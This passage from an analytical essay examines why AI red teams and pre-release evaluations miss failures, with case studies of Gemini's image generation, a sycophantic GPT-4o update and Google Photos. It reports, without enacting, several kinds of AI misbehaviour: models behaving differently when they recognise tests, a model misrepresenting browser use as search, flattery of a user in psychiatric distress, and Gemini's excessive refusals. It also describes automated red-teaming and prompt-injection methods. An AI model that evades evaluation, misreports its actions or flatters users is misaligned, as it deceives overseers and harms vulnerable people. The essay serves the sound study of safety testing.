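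The organisers chose what those people looked for by setting three tasks: to get harmful food advice out of a meal planner, to make a travel adviser produce errors or absurd itineraries, and to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. A participant worried about racial bias would have had to test for it through one of these tasks, for example by asking for a film recommendation. The organisers then invited the 30 highest scorers to test office software against six categories of risk from a published list, and to judge whether the list was useful. Asking for that judgement was valuable because testers seldom get an official chance to criticise the categories they work from. A third exercise, with the Singaporean government, looked for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

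These crowds may well have found things an in-house team would have missed. But the organisers do not compare them with an in-house team testing the same models, so their case against such teams is untested. Even if the crowds had clearly done better, that would not have shown whether the reason was their background, outlook or independence.

Background has the best evidence of the three, mostly about recognising harm once it appears on the screen.

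No published study appears to have grouped red teamers by outlook, including political views, and compared what they tested. This is a serious gap, because liberals and conservatives reacted very differently to the same figures in the insurance experiments on forbidden statistics. Ganguli and colleagues based their survey on census categories, which leave out politics. Weidinger and colleagues published their participants' religions, ages and disabilities but not their political views.

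A conservative tester might be quicker to check whether a chatbot mocks Christians, and a liberal quicker to check whether it excuses police violence, though professionals may take pride in testing against their own sympathies. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by repeating Anthropic's exercise, with free choice of subject, and adding a short questionnaire about politics.

The effect of independence is also hard to isolate. Anthropic's crowdworkers were not employees, but Anthropic paid them and could offer them more work. The public volunteers owed nothing to the developers, yet they had to follow the organisers' scenarios. Independence probably matters most for the broader kind of red teaming that Singh and colleagues recommend, which also examines conditions inside the organisation that builds the model. Employees doing this work may have to criticise not only the product but also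 the people who decide their pay, for example by reporting that managers ignore complaints about a chatbot's racist jokes.

### When a varied team follows one rule

Suppose that eight testers each have a 70 per cent chance of avoiding a subject, for personal reasons unrelated to anyone else's. The chance that all eight avoid it is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6 per cent. Now suppose the avoidance comes from the workplace, because everyone knows that the subject annoys a vice-president, and there is a 70 per cent chance that this deters the whole team. The chance that nobody tests the subject is then 70 per cent, regardless of how many testers the company has or where they grew up.

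Variety in a red team should help with taboos that people bring to work from their families, religions or countries, because these differ from person to person. The main objection to relying on variety is that it should help much less with taboos people learn at work. Testers with a different upbringing might be willing to discuss a chatbot's obscene jokes, but they would probably still avoid criticising the vice-president's favourite feature.

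Real teams are somewhere between these extremes. In the Portuguese survey, beliefs about speaking up varied more within teams than between them, which means few workplaces teach everyone the same caution. A newcomer may also ask a forbidden question because she doesn't yet know it is forbidden. One such person is enough for a team to imagine a failure, though she may need allies to get a test for it approved. After a year, she may have learned to stop asking.

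Written rules can limit what a red team finds, just as unwritten ones can. The 225 people in DeepMind's exercise were more varied than most red teams, but they all tested the model against a single company's content policy. They could choose the topic of a conversation, but the program assigned the rule they had to try to break. A tester who was worried about flattery would not have been assigned it unless the policy had a rule about it.

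### What automated red teams inherit

Deference to vice-presidents doesn't affect an automated red-teaming system, and the system can generate ten thousand insults about graduates of regional universities without the distress that writing them could cause a person. This is an advantage for subjects that people avoid because the work is upsetting, but someone still has to define what counts as a failure.

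OpenAI's automated red teamer is a recent example. According to *GPT-Red* (2026), its developers want it to be able to attack new models and handle situations it has never seen. It searches for prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model, and for violations of content policy. A flattering answer that the policy allows would not count as a successful attack, even if millions of users objected to it.

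Many other systems rewrite harmful requests taken from public collections. *AutoRed* (2025) criticises this approach because the new prompts stay close in meaning to the old ones. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that most of these collections are in English and that harms to migrants or young people may go unexamined if nobody writes prompts about them.

Training an attacker to succeed can also narrow its methods. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harms and calculated how much the attacks for each harm differed in meaning. By the end, the attackers had kept only about 62 per cent of their original variety, while their success rate against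 a fixed defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have missed this narrowing. Something similar happens to human testers who keep returning to whatever works. The list of harms stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker left to itself would drop whole subjects.

One way to add variety is to have a model pretend to be different people. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful requests in character, for example as a political strategist, a yoga instructor or a stay-at-home mother. Descriptions of the everyday characters included religion and political views, so in principle the method can vary outlook as well as background with little effort. When the system invented its own expert characters, the average attack success rate across six target models rose from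 15 to 22 per cent. Everyday characters added little to the success rate but produced the most varied wording.

The requests still came from an existing collection, so the characters changed the phrasing of the requests more than their topics. GPT-4o, a model trained by one company, did the rewriting for every character. This is another, more extreme case of a varied team working under a single rule. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the characters can be stereotypical and fall far short of real experience.

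An attacking model may also have something like a taboo. AI companies train most models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that won't write a racist sentence will make a poor tester for racism. In Tava's experiment, the attacker's instructions described the task as part of an authorised safety evaluation, and a filter discarded any message that opened with a standard refusal. Once training had begun, at most 2.9 per cent of the attacks in any measurement round were invalid for any reason, so open refusals were rare.

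A low average could still hide a gap in one subject. Tava could compare variety before and after training for only 25 of the 26 harms. All the attacks in the final checks were valid, so the untrained model seems to have produced fewer than two usable attacks out of eight on the remaining harm. It may have been refusing, although the filter also rejected messages that were too short or too long. Such a filter would not catch a model that avoids a subject less openly, by writing an attack too mild to be likely to work.

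The model that judges the answers can have blind spots too. If its developers train it on ratings from people outside a group, it will presumably miss some hate speech that members of the group would notice.

When testing is automated, variety matters most among the people who write the list of harms. *Towards Automated Evaluation of Socio-Technical Harms in LLMs* describes a list that was written with philosophers, legal scholars and social scientists, and checked against a survey of 250 ordinary users, before the testing was automated. Such a list should include harms that engineers would overlook. It is less likely to include a harm that philosophers, lawyers and the public all find improper to mention, particularly if the survey covers only harms already on the list.

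Deng and colleagues also gave their system to 11 professional AI testers, who could write their own characters. All but one wrote at least one character based on themselves. They were more reluctant to make a prompt more harmful when they wrote as "I" than when they wrote about an invented person. "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back," one said. This result is perhaps the nearest thing to a direct observation of red teamers holding themselves back.

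These professionals had full permission to be offensive, and nobody's launch was at stake. Their reluctance resembles the feeling of contamination in Tetlock's experiments, and it affected the test before there was any finding to report. But there were only 11 of them, and they were thinking aloud in front of researchers, so they may have been protecting their image. Their reluctance was also about how far to push a subject that somebody else had chosen. The study did not examine whether the same discomfort would have stopped them from choosing it.

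## Why outsiders can find failures quickly without any taboo

A red team comfortable with every subject would still miss failures that customers found within days, because customers have far more conversations with a chatbot than any red team can. This difference in scale is the strongest alternative to the taboo explanation, but it doesn't account for every miss. Some arithmetic helps show which ones it can explain.

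### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction p of its conversations and evaluators run n tests. Each test has a 1 − p chance of missing the failure, so the chance that all n tests miss it is (1 − p)^n. If the chatbot fails once in 10,000 conversations and the evaluators run 2,000 tests, that chance is 0.9999^2,000, or about 82 per cent. They would need about 30,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. After release, a million conversations will produce about 100 failures, and a single customer who posts a screenshot can make the problem public.

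The real difference in scale is often larger. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day.

OpenAI has tried to narrow the gap by taking recent ChatGPT conversations, removing the older model's reply and having the new model write its own, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Its researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations, but they could not expect to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a test of one million would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users in mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*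 (2026). If each of them had only one conversation a week, about 100 people a week would encounter that failure.

Companies can sometimes estimate the risk of failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad answer, then extrapolated from the ten worst prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

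But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that such a forecast can be far too low when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input. On toxic prompts from real users, the forecast underestimated the risk that a reply would open with an offensive word for all eleven models in the study. Statistics can therefore partly make up for a shortage of tests, but they can't do much about a subject that nobody tests.

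### Common failures on a neglected subject

Some failures are common once somebody raises the right subject. If a chatbot fails on half of all prompts about a subject, the chance that five such tests all miss the failure is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. The greater number of tests run by outsiders is therefore a poor explanation for why an internal team missed it. Most likely nobody on the team tried the subject, or an evaluator saw the failure but did not record or report it, or managers knew and did not act.

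A chatbot can fail rarely overall but often on a particular subject. If one conversation in 5,000 concerns that subject and the chatbot fails in half of those, it fails in one conversation in 10,000. Evaluators who replayed 2,000 ordinary conversations chosen at random would have an 82 per cent chance of missing the failure, while one evaluator who thought to test the subject would probably find it within a few tries. So it matters how evaluators choose their tests as well as how many they run.

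A popular chatbot can have a million conversations in its first hour, so days since launch is a poor measure of how quickly outsiders found a failure. A better measure is how many times people raised the subject before one of them saw the failure. Evaluators could easily have made three attempts themselves, but if it took 300,000, scale is enough to explain why they missed it.

Developers may also miss a failure they had enough data to find, because they don't know to look for it. In a replay study of several past releases, OpenAI identified one new kind of misbehaviour, which it calls "calculator hacking". The model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. In GPT-5.1 it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, and OpenAI concluded that replaying conversations would have revealed it before release. Arithmetic is an unlikely taboo, so the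 behaviour was probably missed because nobody had thought of a model doing this.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance of exposing the failure. If the chances differ, one can multiply the separate chances of a miss, (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and so on, but the tests must still be independent, and real tests often aren't. Suppose a chatbot always fails on half of the possible wordings of a question and never fails on the other half. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and submits it five times has a 50 per cent chance of missing the failure, compared with about 3 per cent for five wordings picked independently. Milder versions of this problem are probably common, since Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful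 answer by several orders of magnitude.

Skilled evaluators choose prompts that are more likely than a customer's to cause trouble, so 2,000 of their tests may reveal as many failures as a much larger number of ordinary conversations. The small number of tests is therefore a weaker excuse for missing failures that attackers would look for, such as giving instructions for weapons. The evaluators' skill makes little difference to finding flattery if none of them is trying to provoke it.

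Finally, a 3 per cent chance of missing each failure adds up over a long list. A company that runs five independent tests for each of 100 such failures will miss about three of them by chance. If those three become public, critics may look for and find something their subjects have in common.

### Deadlines, metrics and memorable failures

Launch pressure can also cause a team to miss failures by reducing the number of tests it runs. If a deadline cuts a programme from 20,000 tests to 2,000, the chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations rises from 14 to 82 per cent. An evaluator who sees something odd on the last afternoon may also have no time to repeat the test or write it up.

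The company misses other failures because it trusts the wrong measurement. OpenAI found that the difficult prompts it uses for launch decisions predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in a new model less accurately than replayed conversations did, among behaviours whose frequency changed substantially. Difficult prompts are still useful for finding severe, rare problems, but a good score on them is weak evidence about ordinary use. Two models can also get similar scores on a safety test and differ roughly tenfold in how often they fail, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

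In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) found a related problem in ten self-audits published by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The audits contained 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination. By the researchers' count, 17 of these involved an assumed hostile user, an attempt to elicit a biased answer or an explicitly harmful setting such as hate speech, although few people use chatbots in these ways.

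A teacher might instead ask for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. In an example the researchers cite, a model wrote about John, the star of his Spanish class, and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico and was struggling. The story contains no slur for an automated toxicity scorer to detect, and it is fairly harmless on its own. The bias appears when someone reads a thousand such stories and counts which characters need help. These companies had tested for racial bias, but mainly where a user or a prompt invites it, so a taboo on the whole subject can't explain the omission.

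Sometimes the version that customers receive differs from the one that evaluators tested. A manager may approve new instructions for the chatbot the night before launch, or engineers may connect it to a new tool. OpenAI warns that past conversations may not match what people do after a major product change, so even thoroughly replaying them can miss failures that depend on new habits.

A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) list this and insufficient coverage as general weaknesses of such tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on OpenAI's replay method. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model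 labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replayed ones as tests, but it labelled almost all conversations from some traditional evaluations as tests. If a model misbehaves only when it believes a conversation is real, p is zero in every test it recognises, so running more of those tests won't reveal the misbehaviour.

Press coverage can make taboo subjects seem more common among missed failures than they are, because a chatbot that insults a religious group makes a better story than one that misreads a table. Suppose evaluators miss 50 failures, of which 10 involve taboo subjects and 40 are dull. If journalists write about 8 of the 10 and only 4 of the 40, two-thirds of the stories will involve taboo subjects, although those subjects account for only a fifth of the misses.

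Hindsight makes a miss look worse than it was. After an incident, everyone knows which five tests would have revealed the problem. Beforehand, the evaluators might have had 3,000 plausible failures to test for. Five tests for each would mean 15,000 tests, and somebody would first have to think of all 3,000 failures. The fair question is whether the team, given what it knew then, should have tested this subject ahead of the ones it chose.

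### What developers publish, and what outsiders publish

The best available comparison of insiders and outsiders covers many subjects, so it depends less on famous incidents. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, mostly from companies, and 248 evaluation sources published after release, mostly by outsiders.

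The researchers searched developers' websites for technical reports, blog posts and similar documents. They found outside work by searching for peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards on each of seven subjects. Volunteers then scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 if it described no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. For costs and emissions, the scorers also gave credit for technical details such as the hardware used. Two people scoring the same item independently gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases.

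Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. At release, developers omitted some subjects much more often than others:

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data workers and content moderators | 92% |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% |
| Environmental costs | 59% |
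| Financial costs | 54% |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% |

The difference in average scores exaggerates how much better outsiders are. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, but outside papers were usually included because they had evaluated the subject. The published averages imply that the 61 release reports that included something on bias scored about 2.1 on it. Developers who write about bias tend to give concrete results, so much of the difference comes from those who publish nothing about it.

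Outsiders left gaps too. They published no evaluations of working conditions, the subject developers omitted most often, because such evaluations require information only the developers have. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, outsiders spread their efforts unevenly. About half of their results (1,388 of 2,719) concerned sensitive content, which was also the subject developers covered most.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on models or evaluations, five of them at for-profit companies. One company employee said bias was considered to a reasonable extent but was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Others blamed a lack of good methods, or said companies focus on toxic language because it threatens their reputation.

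The remarks about bias and the environment are the closest the study comes to evidence of taboos. But the interviewers showed people charts of the gaps before asking for an explanation, which may have encouraged them to find one. And the employee who talked about the environment was describing what companies publish, while the one who downplayed bias implied that the company did consider it.

Fear of embarrassment seems to make developers report on some subjects and stay silent on others. Hate speech is as awkward a subject as any in the table, yet developers report on it more than any other, possibly because customers can make a chatbot produce it whether or not the company has tested for it. A company can avoid embarrassment over the electricity it used to train a model by not reporting the figure, since customers can't measure it themselves.

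Developers may run tests they don't publish, so a gap in their published results doesn't prove a gap in their testing. A company that ran 4,000 tests for bias and kept the results private would score 0, the same as a company that ran none. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without any accompanying evaluations, and fairness results appeared about a year and a half later. The researchers' interview guide included an optional question about evaluations that companies had run but not reported. The answers could have helped distinguish unreported tests from tests that were never run, but the published findings don't include any. Three of the seven subjects (working conditions, financial costs and environmental costs) also fall outside red teaming as most companies practise it, because no prompt would reveal them.

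Changes over time are more suggestive. Meta described bias evaluations in detail for several early models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the company clearly knew how to run such tests. It stopped either running them or describing them. Developers' average scores for bias fell after 2022, but they were erratic and rose sharply in the last quarter of the study, so one shouldn't read too much into a single company's decline.

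The employee who said that the company downplayed bias also said that sensitive content is tested very intensively, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This would leave whole subjects untested, much as a taboo would, but for a commercial reason that the employee could state plainly to an interviewer who promised anonymity.

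### What each explanation predicts

If these explanations are to compete with the claim about taboos, they should predict different patterns of misses:

| Explanation | What evaluators should miss |
|---|---|
| Taboo | Failures on awkward subjects, even those that a few tests would reveal |
| Scale | Rare failures on any subject |
| Ignorance | Failures that are new, or that affect people unlike the testers |
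| Launch pressure | Failures that are slow to test for, or that come late in the plan |
| Wrong metrics | Failures that the scoring ignores, even when they appear in the test results |
| Changes after testing | Failures that the tested version did not have |
| Models that recognise tests | Failures that appear only in realistic conversations |
| Publicity and hindsight | No particular kind, although the famous misses will be memorable ones |

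The effects of taboo and scale are easiest to tell apart among common failures. Suppose each common failure occurs in half of the relevant prompts and each rare one occurs in 1 in 10,000, and evaluators run five tests for each common failure and 2,000 for each rare one. If scale alone limits them, they will miss about 3 per cent of the common failures and 82 per cent of the rare ones, whether or not the subject is awkward.

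If a taboo also stops the evaluators from testing 60 per cent of awkward subjects, they will miss about 61 per cent of the common failures on those subjects, compared with 3 per cent on ordinary ones. They will miss about 93 per cent of the rare failures on awkward subjects, compared with 82 per cent on ordinary ones. The taboo is equally strong in both cases, but it is hard to notice among rare failures because the evaluators would have missed most of them anyway. An investigator with limited time should therefore study common failures first.

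Even if the missed failures clustered by subject, that would not be enough to establish a taboo. A commercial decision to neglect bias, a legal bar, or a metric that ignores one kind of harm would produce the same pattern. The investigator would still have to ask whether anyone proposed the tests and what stopped them. It may also be hard to tell whether failures were missed because they are rare or because the subject is awkward. Customers may seldom raise an embarrassing subject with a chatbot, and failures on it would then be rare in ordinary conversations but common among the few that touch on it.

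Outsiders can estimate some of the necessary numbers without a company's help. While a model remains available, anyone can ask it about a subject fifty times, in different wordings, and count the failures. To estimate how often a failure occurs in general use, they can replay public conversations. OpenAI tried this with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that 95 per cent of the estimates were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate. Even with errors that large, outsiders can distinguish a failure that happens half the time from one that happens once in 10,000 conversations. The main difficulty is that companies often withdraw or repair a model soon after an embarrassing failure, so outsiders may have only a few days to measure it.

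## Incidents that outsiders exposed, case by case

After users find an embarrassing failure in an AI product, the company sometimes publishes a postmortem explaining what went wrong and why nobody caught it. Reporters may later find employees who remember events differently. With both sources, we can ask the same questions about each incident: what failed, how long after release it came to light, who found it, what the company said, at which of the five stages the process broke down, and whether anything points to a taboo. Neither source is neutral, since companies write postmortems partly to reassure customers, and people who talk to reporters may have a grievance.

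### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot drew popes, colonial figures and America's Founding Fathers as people of colour. Users found it very difficult to get a picture of any white person.

In Google's account, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president, wrote on 23 February that the feature had launched three weeks earlier. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, dates the outcry to 21 February, when a former Google engineer and others began posting examples. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people the next day, but by then the tool had been out for nearly three weeks.

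The delay is odd, because the failure seems to have been common. Some users presumably got strange pictures in the first week and either ignored them or complained to a few followers. Raghavan also wrote that the model had become far more cautious "over time" than Google intended. If he meant after the launch, early users and Google's own evaluators may have used a version that refused less often, though that would account only for the refusals.

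Google attributed the other pictures to overcorrection. Earlier image generators had produced violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people, and Google tuned Gemini to avoid these. Google also wanted the feature to work for users around the world, so that someone who asked for football players would see a range of people. Raghavan said this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He added that Gemini should have drawn a white veterinarian or a Black teacher when asked for one.

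This is a real example of the correction that nobody checks. Raghavan explained why the model misbehaved, but not why nobody at Google noticed or, if somebody did, what Google did about it. Google co-founder Sergey Brin was more direct, saying that Google had "definitely messed up" and blaming the problem mostly on a lack of thorough testing, according to *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024).

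The business newsletter Stratechery quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who called requests for groups such as Vikings "the base case, not an edge case". If Silver was right, a few ordinary prompts would have revealed the problem.

Stratechery blamed Google's culture, arguing that the company was at best frightened of bad press. It quoted the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein on how a company's basic assumptions become "nonconfrontable and nondebatable", which is close to the claim about taboos. But the newsletter inferred the culture largely from the pictures and Gemini's written answers, so its account of the culture is not independent evidence of why the pictures got through.

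#### Fear, and a warning

*Google's Culture of Fear* is based on Solana's interviews with Google employees, whom he did not name. It appeared in Pirate Wires, an outlet openly hostile to Google's diversity policies. Solana wrote that almost all the employees used the phrase "culture of fear". One product manager described himself as right-leaning, "but I've got a career". Others showed Solana guidance against phrases such as "sanity check", on the grounds that it disparages mental illness.

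If these accounts are accurate, they support the first premise, that some subjects are risky to raise at work. A complaint that Gemini drew too few white people could easily have seemed to touch on one of them. But Solana also reported that employees were afraid to challenge almost any process, and he blamed the same fear for Google's lack of new products. Such a broad fear should make evaluators quiet about every kind of failure, so it doesn't explain why they would have missed this one in particular.

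The same article reports that the Gemini team was warned before launch. People close to the project told Solana that the problem had a name, "overdiversification", and that the team knew its system was making results worse for harmless requests.

By their account, the chatbot passed each request for a picture to a smaller language model, which rewrote it. "Show me an auto mechanic" might become a request for an Asian mechanic laughing, an African American woman holding a wrench and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. An image generator then drew the picture from the rewritten request. Anyone who could read the rewritten requests could have predicted that a request for a Viking would be changed in the same way. One source estimated that his colleagues spent about half their engineering hours on this kind of work.

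A warning of this kind weakens the claim that nobody looked. Somebody must have thought of the failure, seen it in a test or predicted it from the design, and told the people responsible. The process would have broken down when those people decided what to do. The second premise, by contrast, is that evaluators avoid the subject and so have nothing to report.

A taboo could still have played a part despite the warning. Solana wrote that other teams tried to help with Gemini and that their efforts were lost or ignored, so the warning may have come from a colleague on another team while the Gemini team's own evaluators avoided the subject. A manager who received the warning might also have worried that delaying the launch would make her look hostile to diversity. In that case the taboo would have affected her response to the failure, and a longer list of tests would not have helped.

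It is also unclear how specific the warning was. An engineer who complained about overdiversification might have been thinking of a picture of a village wedding with an improbable mix of guests, not of how Gemini would depict German soldiers of the 1930s. People also tend to remember having foreseen a scandal after it happens, so an email from January 2024 would be much better evidence than an interview in March.

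The fear and the warning in Solana's article both come from the same unnamed people. Readers who distrust the article can set it aside, but they can't reasonably believe the report of fear and dismiss the warning.

Solana also reported that, after the scandal, the team came to think the offence was that the pictures of Black and Asian Nazis insulted people of colour, not that white people were missing. If so, its new tests might have covered only half of the problem. Raghavan took a broader view in public, writing that Google did not want Gemini to refuse to depict any group.

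#### Haste and other explanations

Other reports blame the pressure to catch up with OpenAI. Michigan Public (2024) described an "arms race" that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The anonymous former employee who told Fox Business about the risk review of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, also described a "code red" in which Google moved whole teams to generative AI. This person said that to be promoted, "you have to launch and you have to land", and that Google's risk assessments had shifted from a model's possible effects on users to its risk to the business. Google disputes the account.

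Haste is a poor explanation for why nobody would type "Viking" into an image generator, which takes less than a minute, but it could easily explain why a manager would ignore a warning. If the team really spent half its engineering hours on diversity, it had time for the subject, though perhaps not for checking whether it had gone too far.

The models were also hard to control. Albergotti (2024), in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, tried OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, and found similar faults. OpenAI's rules required equal representation, but a request for a group of orthopaedic surgeons produced five white men. DALL-E refused to draw a beautiful white model, and when asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew people who weren't Black. OpenAI had some of the same problems as Google, so it is harder to blame something peculiar to Google, though companies that recruit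 from the same universities and neighbourhoods could share a taboo.

Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* suggests a simpler explanation. Image generators had a reputation for producing stereotypes, and Google adjusted people's prompts as a quick fix to avoid more bad publicity. Testers who had spent months looking for stereotypes may not have thought of the opposite problem, even if nobody would have objected to their testing for it.

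Google's test logs could help show where the failure occurred. Suppose evaluators had tried 500 prompts that named Black, Asian or Hispanic people and none that named white people or a historical period. That would be a blind spot, and an investigator would need to ask them whether it came from habit or taboo. If they had tried both kinds of prompt and seen the results, then the finding was lost after testing. In the public evidence, Brin's remark points to the testing itself, while Solana's sources point to the later stage.

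### A flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost everything. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal officials, describes a more worrying exchange. A user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

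Users noticed almost at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

#### How the update passed

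The postmortem describes the review process in unusual detail. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company then had several chances to notice:

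- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good, but no test used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health.
- Internal experts spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said it felt slightly off.
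- A small number of ordinary users tried the update in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI wrote that it reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product. It had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it may not have red-teamed the update at all, in which case a red team unafraid to raise problems would have made no difference.

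The A/B test was misleading. People like flattery, at least for a while, so a model could score higher because it was more sycophantic. Thumbs-up ratings had encouraged the flattery in training, and a similar measure of approval then helped the model pass review. This is a particularly clear example of the wrong-metrics explanation.

Managers chose these encouraging numbers over a few experts' unease, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". It conceded that the experts had picked up on a blind spot in its other tests.

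#### Had anyone named the problem?

OpenAI said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but that nobody had explicitly flagged it for the hands-on testers to check. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

Reporters for The New York Times heard a slightly different story from more than 40 current and former employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that engineers built many candidate versions of the update, and that one known internally as HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. But members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too much. According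 to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem. In OpenAI's version, testers sensed something wrong but did not identify it as sycophancy, so the problem was still poorly defined when managers heard about it. In the reporters' version, the relevant team had named the problem and was discussing it in writing before the launch. Both versions can be true if the managers heard only that the model felt off, or if the people in the Slack channel weren't the ones who did the formal testing. The Georgetown brief includes the question of what internal messages and documents reveal about OpenAI's knowledge before the launch. Those records would show what happened.

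On either account, the process at OpenAI failed twice. Nobody had built a test to measure what the testers sensed, and managers then gave their warning little weight and treated the lack of data as a reason to go ahead. According to research on silence at work, many employees believe they need solid data before they speak up, but some OpenAI testers spoke up without it.

A taboo on discussing sycophancy seems unlikely. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. One safety researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for the behaviour in 2022. OpenAI was working on a test but had not treated the work as urgent.

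Emotional harm had also come up at OpenAI years earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested how an earlier model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Employees argued in memos and on Slack about whether the companion app Replika should use OpenAI's technology. Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

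Employees may have found it awkward to say that HH, a popular version of the update, was bad for people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important yardstick at OpenAI, and HH did well on it, so an evaluator who objected to HH was questioning a number that her managers cared about. Some testers did object, and neither OpenAI nor the reporters describe anyone suffering for it. Some employees spoke to the reporters anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, but this doesn't show that they were afraid to raise concerns with colleagues.

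The Georgetown brief cites a Financial Times report, published two weeks before the update, that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety tests. This could help explain why the sycophancy test wasn't ready, though OpenAI did not mention a shortage of time in its postmortem. Either way, the managers already knew about the experts' misgivings and could have waited.

OpenAI's remedy shows that a company can also release a model with a known failure because fixing it would mean losing other improvements. The version it restored, called GG, dated from late March. Soon afterwards its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was among them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

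Sycophancy was arguably a true blind spot at OpenAI, because more than one update had the same fault and the review process had no test for it. The blind spot formed even though people at the company talked about sycophancy quite freely.

### Google Photos and the camera that Google fixed

In May 2015, Google released its Photos app, which used AI to label the contents of pictures. A couple of months later, a software developer named Jacky Alciné discovered that the app had labelled photos of himself and a friend, both of whom are Black, as "gorillas" (New York Times, *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's*, 2023).

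BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* quotes a company spokeswoman who said Google was "appalled". Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, told Alciné that the error was high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". Taken literally, this means he had thought of the failure beforehand, but he may only have been saying how bad it was. According to IBTimes UK's *Google racist blunder*, he also said the software had previously labelled people of all races as dogs, for similar reasons. Google therefore knew that its software could mistake people for animals, and could easily have asked which people it might mistake for which animals.

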